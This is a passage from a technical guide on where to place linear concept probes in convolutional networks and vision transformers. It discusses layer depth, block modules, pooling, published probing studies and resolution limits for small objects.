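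An IoU of 4% is also a low threshold. The best-known example, a channel for aeroplanes, reached 9.0%. That figure somewhat understates how well the channel matches aeroplanes, because the outlines came from a segmentation network that averaged an IoU of only 23.4% on objects. Thresholding the channel's highest activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from its other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy. To test whether the network used the channels of conv5_3, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important ones for a scene class. Accuracy at distinguishing that class from the others fell to 53.0% on average, close to the 50% expected by chance.

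### Why a linear probe can favour another layer

A channel count shows where a concept has a channel of its own. A linear probe can combine channels, so it may detect the concept much earlier. Suppose a wheel raises each of 16 channels by half a standard deviation, with independent noise in each. With equal numbers of images with and without a wheel, the best single channel classifies 60% of them correctly, while the sum of all 16 gets 84%. If one channel in the next layer computes that sum, the best single-channel accuracy rises from 60% to 84% between the two layers, while the probe's accuracy stays at 84%.

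Fong and Vedaldi found signs of such a shift in AlexNet. For each concept, they checked whether the channels that segmented it well on their own also had large positive weights in the full probe. The correlation was significant for 47% of concepts in the first convolutional layer, 81% in the third and 82% in the fifth, so a channel's performance on its own is a poorer guide to its weight in the first layer than in the later ones. The full probe outperformed the best single channel by a factor of five to six in self-supervised networks, which learn without class labels, and by a factor of two to four in networks trained on labels.

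Probe performance across layers only partly matches the usual order. Fong and Vedaldi found that average performance generally improved with depth, with colours as the notable exception. Kim and colleagues found that the accuracy of CAVs on held-out images was high for colours throughout the network and rose with depth for more abstract concepts such as objects. Some of that rise could come from the architecture alone.

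These results suggest that textures and materials appear in early layers but are easier to read in later ones. Early layers have many texture channels, and a later layer can combine them, which helps a probe. Choosing an early layer for "wood" because texture channels dominate it may therefore reduce accuracy.

A coarse grid can reverse the trend when the task is to locate a concept. Fong and Vedaldi got better results from an earlier GoogLeNet block, which has a 14 × 14 grid, than from the last block, which has a 7 × 7 grid. The last block did worse than VGG-16's last convolutional layer, which also has a 14 × 14 grid, while the earlier block did better.

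### Carrying a layer choice over to another network

Comparing layers across networks can help an analyst who has found a good layer in one network decide where to look in another. In *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) compared the convolutional backbones of three object detectors trained on the COCO dataset (DarkNet, VGG and MobileNetV3). At each layer, they fitted CAVs for "legs", "head" and "torso" and computed the cosine similarity between each CAV and the activations of 200 photographs. They counted two layers as similar if these values were strongly correlated across the photographs. Because the networks were detectors, the results apply to classifiers only by analogy.

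Similarity depended mainly on relative depth, regardless of the total number of layers. CAVs for parts of the face gave higher similarity than those for body parts, and over a wider range of layers. MobileNetV3 was an exception. It matched the other networks in two regions, one at the beginning and one in the middle, which Mikriukov and colleagues attribute to the design of its blocks.

The study supports relative depth as a first guess, but not much more. All the concepts were parts of bodies or faces, so the study couldn't test whether colours come before parts and parts before objects. The example patches for each concept came from layers of one of the three detectors, which may have biased the results towards agreement with that detector. Two layers can also put photographs in a similar order even when the concept isn't easy to read from either.

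Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, did not choose the concepts in advance. For each class, they cut images into patches and collected the patches' activations at a layer in a matrix A, with one row per patch. They then approximated it as

A ≈ UW

Each of the ten rows of W is a direction in activation space, treated as a concept, and U holds the strength of each concept in each patch. The columns of U were correlated between two networks, and the best match was kept for each concept. The average match was highest in the early layers, fell with depth, and rose slightly towards the end. This pattern held in all four pairs of networks, which included two ResNets of different sizes and a ResNet-50 paired with a vision transformer.

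This is compatible with the 2023 result because the two studies measured different things. A middle layer's best match in another network can lie at the same relative depth and still be weaker than the match between early layers. Part of the decline may come from the factorisation. If one network's ten concepts include "ears and snout" and the other's include "ears" and "snout" separately, the correlation drops even though both networks encode the same information.

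Relative depth could be used to match layers between the two ResNets, but not between architectures. Layers 0 to 25 of the ResNet-50 were most similar to layers 0 to 3 of the small vision transformer. A layer choice for colour therefore probably carries over between convolutional networks, while a layer choice for a part or an object needs a new sweep of the layers around the same relative depth.

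### Concepts that break the order

Colour often stays readable at every depth, even in networks whose late layers group images by meaning. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, sorted images by colour warmth, edge density and roughness of texture, and checked how often an image's ten nearest neighbours in a layer shared one of these properties. In the early layers of all four networks, more than 48% did, compared with 15.2% for random neighbours. The share fell considerably in the late layers of the two classifiers, a vision transformer and the convolutional ConvNeXt, but stayed high in DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer. This is compatible with the high CAV accuracy for colour that Kim and colleagues found in late layers, because distances between images depend on all channels at once, whereas a probe needs only one direction in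 which warm and cold images differ.

"Colour" can also mean an object's typical colour, such as yellow for a banana, which may not be visible in the image. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) studies this kind of colour, including in grayscale images. Probes for typical colour tended to improve from early to middle layers, roughly in step with object recognition, but in some models they got worse in late layers while object recognition still improved. An analyst who wants "typically yellow" should therefore search the layers where objects are readable rather than rely on the rule for visible colours.

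Classifiers can also lose a concept that their task doesn't need. Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on bird photographs and pasted a pink square, 20 pixels wide, into some of them. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the images of a single species, the common eider. For the other, it appeared on half the images of every species, so it didn't help identify any of them. The first network developed a concept for the square. A sparse linear regression from the second network's activations predicted that concept with a correlation close to zero, while two other concepts for the same species remained highly predictable. The square was visible in the images, but this type of linear probe could no longer read it at the layer they compared.

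Training can also merge a concept with others that indicate the same class. In a ResNet-50, Kondapaneni and colleagues found a concept that combined the arms of rugby players with the ball. However, they identified it by looking at the patches, and some merging is unavoidable with only ten concepts per class. A probe trained to detect arms might still separate them from the ball. Merging can also inflate the score of a probe for "wheel". Testing the probe only on photographs of cars, some with the wheels hidden, shows whether it detects more than the class.

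### A current network with an irregular curve

In ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, probe accuracy may not change smoothly with depth. Mahaut and Baroni fitted a yes/no probe for each ImageNet class at each layer. In the classifier version with 350 million parameters, accuracy for many classes jumped up and down between neighbouring layers, and different classes peaked at different depths. In an extreme case, accuracy for "pizza" reached 100% early, fell to 50% for several layers, and then spiked repeatedly.

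Small test sets probably contributed to the unevenness of ConvNeXt's probe curve. The probes used ImageNet's validation images, 50 per class, with 10% held out for testing, or about five per class. But Mahaut and Baroni tested the other networks' probes on the same share of images and mostly got smoother curves. ConvNeXt's nearest neighbours, which are measured without any fitting, also changed irregularly from layer to layer. Differences in scale between channels could still distort both results, so the sweep is worth repeating with standardised channels.

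Mahaut and Baroni suggest that the jumps might come from the local filters of convolutional networks. That explanation is incomplete, because in their additional experiments the neighbours changed much more smoothly in two ConvNeXt versions trained without class labels. Probing every block is safest for a ConvNeXt classifier.

### Where to start

The starting points below follow from the evidence above. Depths refer only to convolutional layers, and each comparison assumes the same number of probe inputs at every layer.

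| Concept | Start at | Look elsewhere if |
|---|---|---|
| Visible colour | An early layer, for its fine grid | Accuracy keeps rising with depth by more than the error bars |
| Texture or material | The middle, then later layers | An early layer does as well |
| Object part | About four-fifths of the way through | The last layer does at least as well on images of a single class |
| Whole object or scene, present or absent | The last layer | An earlier layer ties with it or wins |
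| Whole object, located in the image | The last layer before the grid becomes too coarse for the object | The next, coarser layer gives a higher IoU for objects of that size |
| Property that doesn't help to separate the classes | The first half | A late layer does as well and clearly beats an untrained network |

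## Which blocks and modules to probe in vision transformers

In a plain vision transformer, the patch grid is the same size in every block, so reading a deeper block doesn't reduce resolution. An analyst still has to choose the block, the place inside the block, and how to turn 196 patch vectors into one prediction. Most probing work reads the residual stream at the end of a block out of habit. Recent measurements suggest that this habit lowers accuracy by a few points on some datasets and by almost nothing on others.

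### Eight places to read in one block

Written out in full, a block takes the vector z at one position through eight steps:

| Reading point | Computation | Length in ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| First normalisation | a = norm₁(z) | 768 |
| Attention output | m = attention(a) | 768 |
| First residual sum | r = z + m | 768 |
| Second normalisation | b = norm₂(r) | 768 |
| First feedforward layer | u = W₁b + c₁ | 3,072 |
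| Feedforward activation | h = GELU(u) | 3,072 |
| Second feedforward layer | v = W₂h + c₂ | 768 |
| Second residual sum (block output) | z_new = r + v | 768 |

Each normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each channel. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. Some larger models replace the activation step with a gated version, h = σ(W₁b) ⊙ W₃b, where σ is the activation function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element.

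Some of these points are closely related. The second feedforward layer is a linear function of the activation, so every linear probe on v has an exact equivalent on h:

w · v = (W₂ᵀw) · h + w · c₂

The first feedforward layer's output u is likewise a linear function of the second normalisation's output b. Unless W₁ loses a dimension, b is also a linear function of u, so probes on b and u can compute exactly the same scores, although u is four times as long. Any difference in their measured accuracies must come from how the probes were fitted, such as with a weight penalty that affects the two differently. Averaging over patches is also linear, so both relations still hold after averaging.

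### Class token, averaged patches or single patches

The original vision transformer computes its class scores from the class token alone. An analyst who averages the patch vectors that leave its last block is therefore reading vectors that the network doesn't use and that training doesn't directly shape. The patch vectors that leave the previous block still matter, because the class token can attend to them in the last block.

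The average of the patch tokens can be a good vector to read. Two studies probed a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, read the class token, while a larger study by Odonnat and colleagues averaged the patch tokens. On eight of the nine datasets the studies share, the patch average from the last block's output scored higher than the class token did at its best block. On CIFAR-100, the patch average reached 75.0% accuracy and the class token 69.6%. The studies may have fitted their probes differently, so averaging the patches may not explain the whole gap.

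Averaging is less suitable for a concept that fills only a few patches. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, asked whether a concept appears anywhere in an image. They fitted a concept vector to labelled patches, scored every patch of a new image by its dot product with that vector, and compared several ways of combining the scores. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for linear probes on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that takes both images and text:

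| Dataset | Highest patch score | Mean patch score | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Pascal (objects and parts) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| OpenSurfaces (materials) | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

Each method used its own layer and threshold for each concept, chosen on validation images. The class token also had its own concept vector, but the mean over patches used a vector fitted to single patches, so a probe fitted directly to averaged patches might narrow the gap. The direction of the result still agrees with the one-cell wheel calculation in the section on measurement.

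### The largest comparison of modules

Odonnat and colleagues probed 15 models with between 22 million and 7 billion parameters. The models come from four families: supervised ViT classifiers, the self-supervised DINOv2 and DINOv3, and AIMv2, which learns by generating image patches and text in sequence. The 18 datasets range from flowers and pets to satellite images, sketches and microscopy. The team probed each of the models' 340 blocks at eight points, using the 18 datasets and, for a separate experiment, 15 corrupted test sets, for a total of 89,760 evaluations.

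The probe was a logistic regression on averaged patches, with standardised channels and the same penalty everywhere. Its target was always the class of the whole image. The baseline was the standard choice, the output of the last block. If acc(ℓ, m) is the test accuracy at block ℓ and module m, the gain over the baseline is

g(ℓ, m) = acc(ℓ, m) − acc(last block, block output)

and the study defines three maxima:

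- layer gain = the largest g(ℓ, block output) over all blocks ℓ
- module gain = the largest g(last block, m) over all modules m
- joint gain = the largest g(ℓ, m) over all blocks and modules

On Quickdraw, a dataset of simple line drawings, the baseline for DINOv2 with 307 million parameters reached 59.6%. Probing the feedforward activation in the last block reached 63.0%, and probing the best combination of block and module reached 68.0%, 8.4 points above the baseline.

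All three maxima use test accuracy, so they are upper bounds, as the study acknowledges, and luck inflates them as it does the best layer of a sweep. The texture dataset DTD has 1,880 test images. If all 192 places to probe in a 24-block model were equally good, the highest-scoring one would beat the baseline on DTD by about 0.8 points by chance, even if their errors had a correlation of 0.9. The four models with 307 million parameters have reported joint gains of 0.6 to 2.6 points on DTD, so luck could account for a fair part of them. On Quickdraw, with 34,500 test images, the effect is negligible.

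The feedforward activation was in the best pair of block and module for 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, which is too often to be due to chance. The second normalisation was next at 9.3%, and the usual choice, the block output, was in the best pair for 5.9%. The best block for the activation was generally in the second half of the network.

This suggested always reading the activation in the last block, which needs no search for each dataset. This rule beat the baseline in 63.7% of the 270 combinations and, by the study's measure, recovered 41.9% of the joint gain on average. The best block output recovered 31.9% and the activation at its best block recovered 78.1%, but both of these figures come from a search on test accuracy. Odonnat and colleagues also chose the last-block rule after seeing these same results.

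The averages for individual models are less flattering. The table shows the change in mean accuracy over the 18 datasets, in percentage points, with the models of each family ordered from smallest to largest:

| Family | Change from reading the last activation | Mean joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | −6.6, +2.2, +3.0 | 3.4, 4.3, 3.9 |
| DINOv2 | +0.7, +1.6, +1.3, +1.1 | 1.8, 2.7, 2.4, 2.3 |
| DINOv3 | −1.0, −0.3, +0.4, −0.8 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.7, 1.1 |
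| AIMv2 | +0.8, +0.6, +0.5, +0.5 | 1.8, 1.6, 1.6, 1.5 |

Over all 15 models, the rule gained about 0.3 points out of a possible 2.2, or roughly an eighth. The published figure of 41.9% is an average of percentages, but a plain average of them would also be much lower. For example, on the Pets dataset, ViT-Base lost 6.4 points where the best place would have gained 0.4. The published figure therefore probably counts a loss as zero recovery. The rule looks reasonable for DINOv2 and AIMv2, where every model improved on average, but it made three of four DINOv3 models slightly worse. It is a bad choice for ViT-Base because accuracy at the activation drops sharply in the last blocks, although the activation often beat the baseline at intermediate blocks.

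### How far the activation's length explains its advantage

The activation is usually several times as long as the block output, and a longer vector gives a linear probe more to work with. Odonnat and colleagues tested this explanation with the first feedforward layer, which is exactly as long as the activation. Mean accuracies in the last block, for the models with 307 million parameters, were:

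| Family | Block output | First feedforward layer | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 66.0 | 64.3 | 68.2 |
| DINOv2 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| DINOv3 | 79.8 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| AIMv2 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

The first feedforward layer did worse than the block output in every family, and the study concludes that length alone can't explain the activation's advantage. But this comparison is a weak control for length. In ViT-Large, the first feedforward layer's 4,096 numbers are all linear functions of the 1,024 numbers from the second normalisation, so the longer vector gives the probe no more freedom. GELU breaks this dependence, so the activation can have up to 4,096 independent channels, which may well account for part of the gain.

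Two other controls would separate the explanations better. One is to reduce the activation to 1,024 random combinations of its channels before fitting the probe. The other is to replace W₁ with a random matrix of the same size, apply GELU and probe the result. If the random matrix did as well as the learned W₁, the advantage would come from the nonlinear expansion and depend little on what the network had learned.

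Averaging over patches might also make the activation's output easier to probe than its input. Suppose a channel of the first feedforward layer is +1 in half the patches of one image and −1 in the other half, and 0 everywhere in a second image. Its average is 0 for both images. If the activation then sets negative values to zero, as GELU roughly does, the averages become 0.5 and 0, and a linear probe can tell the images apart.

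This can't be the whole explanation, because the activation also did well in the smaller study, which used a single vector without averaging. Odonnat and colleagues compared the eight modules of one ViT-Base on 11 datasets, taking each module at its best block. The activation scored highest on seven: five corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and two sets of clip art and sketches. Its lead over the second normalisation was 1.0 to 3.8 points.

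But the same results show clear signs that the probes were poorly fitted. On CIFAR-10, the activation scored 85.3% and the second feedforward layer 90.0%, even though a probe on the activation can reproduce any probe on that layer. The second feedforward layer also scored higher than the activation on the flower and pet datasets. On the clip art, the second normalisation beat the first feedforward layer by 2.6 points, even though any probe on one can be reproduced on the other. Fitting errors were therefore about as large as most of the activation's leads, and they may also explain its apparent weakness on easy datasets. Tuning the penalty separately for each module, as the section on measurement recommends for each layer, would remove much of this doubt.

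### Unfamiliar images and the best depth

In the smaller study, Odonnat and colleagues examined why the last blocks sometimes do worse than earlier ones. They attributed this to distribution shift, a mismatch between the images used in pretraining and those the network is given later. They probed the block outputs of ViT-Base on flowers, ordinary CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 with altered contrast and CIFAR-10 with speckle noise. The last blocks fell further behind the middle ones with each dataset, in that order. When they fine-tuned the whole network on each dataset and probed it again, accuracy was highest at the end of the network on all four.

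They had no direct measure of the shift, so they ordered the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning. That order also reflects how hard the images are, since speckle noise destroys detail regardless of what a network was trained on. Fine-tuning both exposes the network to the new images and trains its last block to separate the same classes that the probe will have to predict. The experiment shows that last blocks specialise in their training task, but it doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar images from that of unfamiliar classes.

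In the larger study, Odonnat and colleagues replaced this ordering with a numerical measure of each dataset's transfer difficulty, the baseline's mean error over all 15 models. Harder datasets tended to have a larger joint gain (Spearman's ρ = 0.87).

Much of this correlation may only reflect room for improvement. A probe that is right 99.6% of the time can gain at most 0.4 points, while one at 60% can gain 40. Dividing the gain by the baseline's error corrects for this. For the four models with 307 million parameters, probing at the best place removed on average about 16% of the errors on the nine easier datasets and about 10% on the nine harder ones, even though the harder datasets gained more points. The figure for the easier datasets is imprecise, because a rounding difference of 0.1 points matters when only 0.4% of the answers are wrong.

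Odonnat and colleagues provide better evidence about depth. They trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 and tested them on images with five kinds of corruption, including snow and motion blur, at three levels of severity. As the corruption became more severe, the joint gain grew and the best depth moved towards earlier blocks. Room for improvement can inflate the gain, but it does not explain why the best block moved.

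Here the shift is between the probe's own training and test images, unlike when a network is probed on a new dataset. For example, someone might fit a probe for "car" on clear daytime photographs and then run it on images from a camera in the rain. The block that scores best on daytime validation images may then be too late in the network, so the validation set should include degraded images.

One explanation for the move is that the last layers of a classifier make the representations of images in the same class more similar and discard other differences. Odonnat and colleagues cite several studies of this compression, mostly in networks trained for a single task. Compression would also be consistent with the loss of the pink square described in the section on convolutional classifiers.

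### Why studies disagree about intermediate blocks

Published results, summarised by Odonnat and colleagues, conflict on whether the last block is the best one to probe. Skean and colleagues (2025) found that intermediate layers helped in language models and in autoregressive vision models, which learn to predict an image piece by piece. For ViT and DINOv2, they found the last layer best. Bolya and colleagues (2025), who developed Perception Encoder, found the best embeddings in intermediate layers of contrastive models, which learn to match images with their descriptions. Uselis and Oh (2025) also found an advantage for intermediate layers in ViT, particularly under distribution shift. The DINOv3 paper (2025), however, reported that classification accuracy rose smoothly towards the last layers.

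Skean and colleagues' explanation was the training objective. Autoregressive training is probably not the main cause, because AIMv2 would then gain much more than the other families from a free choice of block and module. Choosing the best place removed 15.7% of the baseline's errors for ViT, 12.1% for DINOv2, 10.8% for AIMv2 and 7.6% for DINOv3. On Quickdraw, intermediate blocks clearly beat the last one in all four families. The objective may still contribute, because differences in the families' data and architecture could mask its effect. The error reduction shrinks as the number of image patches and other tokens seen in pretraining grows, from about 0.25 trillion for ViT to 3.9 trillion for DINOv3, but with only four families this is suggestive at most.

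The choice of test data explains more of the conflict. Odonnat and colleagues point out that Skean and colleagues ran their vision experiments only on ImageNet, which was part of the pretraining data of the models they tested. In the larger study, no place in the 307-million-parameter DINOv3 model beat the last block's output on pets or paintings, but the best place beat it by 7.0 points on Quickdraw. The smooth rise that the DINOv3 developers reported is therefore compatible with an intermediate block being much better on other data.

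The difference probably extends beyond unfamiliar images. The largest DINOv2 model improved from 72.2% to 82.2% at identifying types of aircraft in ordinary photographs. That dataset stands out because its classes differ in small details, which a last block may not be trained to keep.

Pooling alone can't explain the conflict either. The smaller study read the class token and the larger one averaged patches, yet both found cases where intermediate blocks were better. Pooling can change the size of the effect, because averaging puts the last block of a supervised ViT at a disadvantage. But the activation also collapsed in the last blocks of ViT-Base with the class token, so unused patch vectors are not the only cause of the collapse.

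This evidence best supports the explanation based on the match between the pretraining task and the new images and classes. If it is right, the last block should do well for concepts close to what the network learned to distinguish, and searching across blocks should help for other concepts.

### Concepts that occupy part of an image

Both studies by Odonnat and colleagues predict one class per image, such as "beagle" or "sketch of a bridge". Neither tests whether a probe can find a wheel or identify the patches that contain it. The results of Goldberg and colleagues are more relevant to these questions because they concern objects, parts and materials that fill part of a scene.

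Goldberg and colleagues found that most concepts in the image datasets were easiest to detect in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct at about 78% or 90% of the model's depth. They sampled only nine depths, the last four being 65%, 78%, 90% and 100%, so the true optimum for one of these concepts could lie anywhere between 65% and 100%. The average F1 levelled off around the middle layers and fell slightly at the last one, so probing a layer well before the best one may lower F1 only slightly.

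Their explanation for the rise with depth is that attention widens existing differences between patches. Let sᵢ be the score of patch i for a concept, and consider an idealised attention head that both looks for the concept and writes it back:

sᵢ′ = sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(γ sᵢ sⱼ)

The softmax turns the products into weights that add up to 1, and λ and γ set the strength of the head. Goldberg and colleagues prove that the gap Δ between any two patches then becomes (1 + λγV)Δ, where V is a positive variance of the scores under these attention weights. When a few scores are much higher than the rest, the gaps at the top grow fastest. After many such steps, all patches attend to the same extreme ones and the relative differences shrink again.

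Real blocks contain many heads and a feedforward network, so the formula describes one of several tendencies. Goldberg and colleagues found support for this tendency by removing heads. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, removing the heads most closely aligned with the concept shrank the gap between the highest-scoring patches and typical ones more than removing random heads did.

The result also limits how well a single threshold can segment a concept. Even at the best depth, only about 40% of the patches that showed an OpenSurfaces material scored above the 98th percentile of patches from images without it. Detection worked best with a threshold that only the top 5% to 10% of a concept's patches exceeded. Such a threshold can establish that an image contains wood, but it would miss most of the patches that show it.

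Goldberg and colleagues took their negative patches only from images without the concept, because attention can spread information about a concept to neighbouring patches. This makes sense for detection, but these distributions don't show how well a layer separates a table from the floor beside it. Among the probes covered so far, Sanghavi's predictions for single patches of a ViT-Base test location most directly, and they did best between about 40% and 70% of the model's depth. Those probes predicted distance and object boundaries, which are geometric properties, so this range may not apply to objects such as wheels.

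### A cheap search order for a new model

Collecting the activations takes little compute or storage if the task needs only averages. For a ViT with 24 blocks and 307 million parameters, a single run of the network yields the averaged vectors from all eight points in every block, which take up about 1.4 megabytes per image. Without averaging, the activations take up close to 200 times as much space. The order below assumes that the task is to detect whether a concept is present and that all choices are made on validation images.

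1. Fit a probe to the last block's output, averaged over patches, and another to its class token if the model has one. For a concept that fills only a few patches, also fit one to single patches and take the highest score.
2. With the best of these pooling rules, fit probes to the block output and to the feedforward activation at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the depth. Tune the penalty separately for each.
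3. At the best depth, add the second normalisation, which the smaller study recommends as the safer choice when the shift is hard to judge. Then try the winning module in the blocks on either side.
4. If the 50% point wins, or if the probe will have to work on degraded or unusual images, extend the search to 20%, 30% and 40%.
5. Keep the last block's output unless another place beats it by more than the error bars.

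The first three steps need fewer than 20 probes, compared with 192 for a full search of eight modules in 24 blocks. The preference for the activation is based on results for image-level classes. In language models, the larger study found that the second normalisation at about 60% of the depth worked best instead, so advice for those models doesn't carry over directly.

When the goal is to locate a concept, the search should start with the block output at every third block from about a third of the depth onwards, using single patches and outlines as labels. The feedforward activation is worth one extra trial at the best block, but the evidence for it comes from probes that predict a single label per image, and the activation takes four times the storage.

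## Small and distant objects in low-resolution layers

A camera with a focal length of f pixels shows a person H metres tall, standing Z metres away, with a height of

h = f · H / Z

pixels. With f = 1,000, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall is 85 pixels high at 20 m and about 24 at 70 m. In a layer with a stride of 32, the near figure spans 2.7 cells and the distant one 0.76 of a cell. At a stride of 8, the distant figure spans 3 cells.

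Many classifiers take images of only 224 × 224 pixels. Shrinking a 640-pixel image to that size leaves the distant figure about 8.5 pixels high. The table shows how far away the pedestrian can stand and still be one cell tall:

| Stride | Image at 640 pixels | Image shrunk to 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 213 m | 74 m |
| 16 | 106 m | 37 m |
| 32 | 53 m | 19 m |

Shrinking the image reduces the distance by a factor of 2.9, compared with 2 for doubling the stride. Shrinking also permanently destroys detail, which a large stride doesn't necessarily do. In ResNet-50's last stage, each cell holds 2,048 numbers, compared with 3,072 in the corresponding 32 × 32 patch of colour pixels. The cell could therefore hold a good deal of detail about a small object, but whether the network keeps any depends on training.

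### Three ways to lose a small object

A small object may have too little effect on the activations. The distant pedestrian is about 10 pixels wide and covers 240 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 × 32 cell, or 23%. Suppose a pedestrian who fills a cell raises the probe's score by 4 standard deviations of the noise, and the effect shrinks in proportion to the area covered. With equal numbers of cells with and without a pedestrian, the best threshold then classifies 98% of cells correctly when the pedestrian fills the cell and 68% when the pedestrian is the distant one. The size of this loss has to be measured in a real network, because real networks don't simply average what lies under a cell. For example, a filter that responds strongly to heads, followed by a step that keeps the maximum, can pass on a small figure at almost full strength.

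A detectable object may still be mixed with its surroundings. If a cell full of pedestrian scores +3 and a cell of plain road scores −1.5, the same averaging gives the distant pedestrian on the road a score of about −0.45. A probe fitted to nearby pedestrians rejects this negative score. A probe fitted to distant pedestrians could use a lower threshold of about −1, but it would then also accept a lamp post that scores −0.45 on its own. Telling the pedestrian from the lamp post requires a different weight vector, and one may not exist in that layer.

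The third loss concerns only the outline. If the probe marks one whole 32 × 32 cell for the 24 × 10 figure, the IoU is at most 240/1,024, or 0.23. The next table gives the highest IoU that any mask made of whole cells can reach, with the figure in the most favourable position:

| Stride | Pedestrian at 70 m (24 × 10 pixels) | Pedestrian at 20 m (85 × 35 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
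| 16 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 32 | 0.23 | 0.82 |

The distant figure falls entirely inside a single 32-pixel cell in only about one placement in five. If it stands halfway across the border between two cells, the maximum IoU drops to 0.12. A layer sweep scored by IoU will therefore favour early layers for distant objects, even if deep layers detect them better. Reporting detection separately from IoU avoids this.

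Interpolation softens the limit. Net2Vec's probe enlarges the score map before thresholding it, so the edge of a mask can run through the middle of a cell. Suppose one cell scores p and all its neighbours score −q. At a point that lies a fraction u of a cell sideways and v of a cell vertically from the centre, the blended score is

−q + (p + q)(1 − u)(1 − v)

and the mask covers the points where this is positive. A larger q gives a smaller mask. If the distant figure stands in the centre of its cell, the best choice is q ≈ 1.7p, which raises the IoU from 0.23 to 0.56. If it stands in a corner, the same kind of mask reaches only about 0.20, because it stays centred on the cell. It can shift towards the figure only if the neighbouring cells have unequal scores.

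These limits apply to a probe with one output per cell, but the layer may also encode positions within a cell. For example, the patch embedding in ViT-Base maps the 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values of a patch to 768 numbers, which is enough dimensions to preserve all the values. An analyst can test for this finer information by fitting a separate weight vector for each quarter of a cell.

### Near, middle and distant cars

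*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* reports a result that seems to follow from this arithmetic. The study fitted one LoCE to the cars in each photograph from the COCO dataset. It grouped these vectors by hierarchical clustering, which merges similar vectors step by step into a tree, and then averaged each group. In the two detectors, DETR (a transformer on top of a ResNet-50) and YOLOv5 (a convolutional network), the groups corresponded to near, middle-distance and distant cars. In the four classifiers, MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, SWIN and a plain ViT-Base, they corresponded only to near and middle-distance cars. The study suggests two possible causes, the low resolution of the classifiers' deep layers and their training on ImageNet photographs that centre on one object. The detectors were trained on COCO, so they differed from the classifiers in both network type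 and training data.

The number of groups is weak evidence on its own, because the cut height for each tree was chosen by hand and a lower cut gives more groups in any network. A stronger test would apply the same cutting rule to all six networks and then check whether car size differs between the groups. Each LoCE also separates a car from the background of the same photograph, so some of the grouping may reflect the type of scene.

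Stride alone doesn't explain which networks had a distant group. The study read both detectors at an intermediate layer and all four classifiers at the last layer before the head. DETR has a stride of 32 at that layer and the ViT a stride of 16, yet only DETR had the distant group. But these strides refer to the image that enters the network, and detectors usually take larger images. The table converts them to pixels of a 640 × 480 photograph, assuming each network's customary input size:

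| Network | Distant group? | Stride at the network's input | Usual input width | Stride in the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | yes | 16 | 640 | 16 |
| DETR | yes | 32 | 1,067 | 19 |
| ViT-Base | no | 16 | 224 | 46 |
| MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, SWIN | no | 32 | 224 | 91 |

At these sizes, the two networks with a distant group also have the finest grids, so low resolution is still a plausible explanation if it includes the input size. A grid that shrinks with depth can't be the whole explanation, because the ViT's grid stays the same size in every block. Running DETR on smaller images and the ViT on larger ones would help test the effect of resolution.

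The study's IoU scores also suggest that deep layers lose more than just small objects. In one set of test photographs, the targets are capybaras, mostly close to the camera. Between a middle layer and the last one tested, EfficientNet's IoU fell from 0.65 to 0.54 on COCO and from 0.84 to 0.75 on the capybaras. The ViT's IoU fell from 0.66 to 0.52 on COCO and from 0.86 to 0.75 on the capybaras. If the loss of small objects were the main cause, the drop should have been much smaller for the capybaras.

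### When the target mask is too coarse

A small object can also disappear from the labels. Before fitting a LoCE, the study resizes the activations and the target mask to a common square grid. It compared four grid sizes on 950 COCO photographs and counted a fit as a failure if its IoU was exactly 0. The table gives the failure rates for four layers:

| Layer | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 | 150 × 150 | 200 × 200 |
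|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, shallowest layer tested | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DETR, second encoder block | 3.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ViT-Base, last block | 15.6% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| YOLOv5, end of the backbone | 51.8% | 22.2% | 11.7% | 6.5% |

The study attributes the failures at 50 × 50 mainly to very small targets, some of which have no pixels left after resizing. On a 640 × 480 photograph, a 50 × 50 grid samples one column every 12.8 pixels. If the resizing copies the nearest pixel, the 10-pixel-wide pedestrian falls between two sampled columns in about 22% of positions. At 100 × 100, the sampled columns are 6.4 pixels apart, so at least one always crosses the pedestrian.

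However, vanished masks can explain only a few of the failures. An empty mask gives an IoU of 0, and therefore a failure, at every layer. At 50 × 50, one of MobileNetV3's layers failed on only 0.3% of the photographs, so at most about three masks can have vanished. The other failures at its shallowest layer, nearly 4% of the photographs, must have had masks with some pixels left. Part of the improvement on finer grids may also come from the definition of failure, because a poor mask is more likely to touch the target in at least one pixel when there are more pixels.

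The grid size can change which layer looks best. At 50 × 50, a backbone layer of YOLOv5 had a mean IoU of 0.69 and two neck layers had 0.59. At 200 × 200, the neck layers of the same network reached 0.72 and the backbone layer 0.71. The study used 100 × 100 as a compromise, since 200 × 200 takes four times as much computation. For distant objects, it helps to check first how many pixels the smallest masks retain.

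### Whether one vector works at every size

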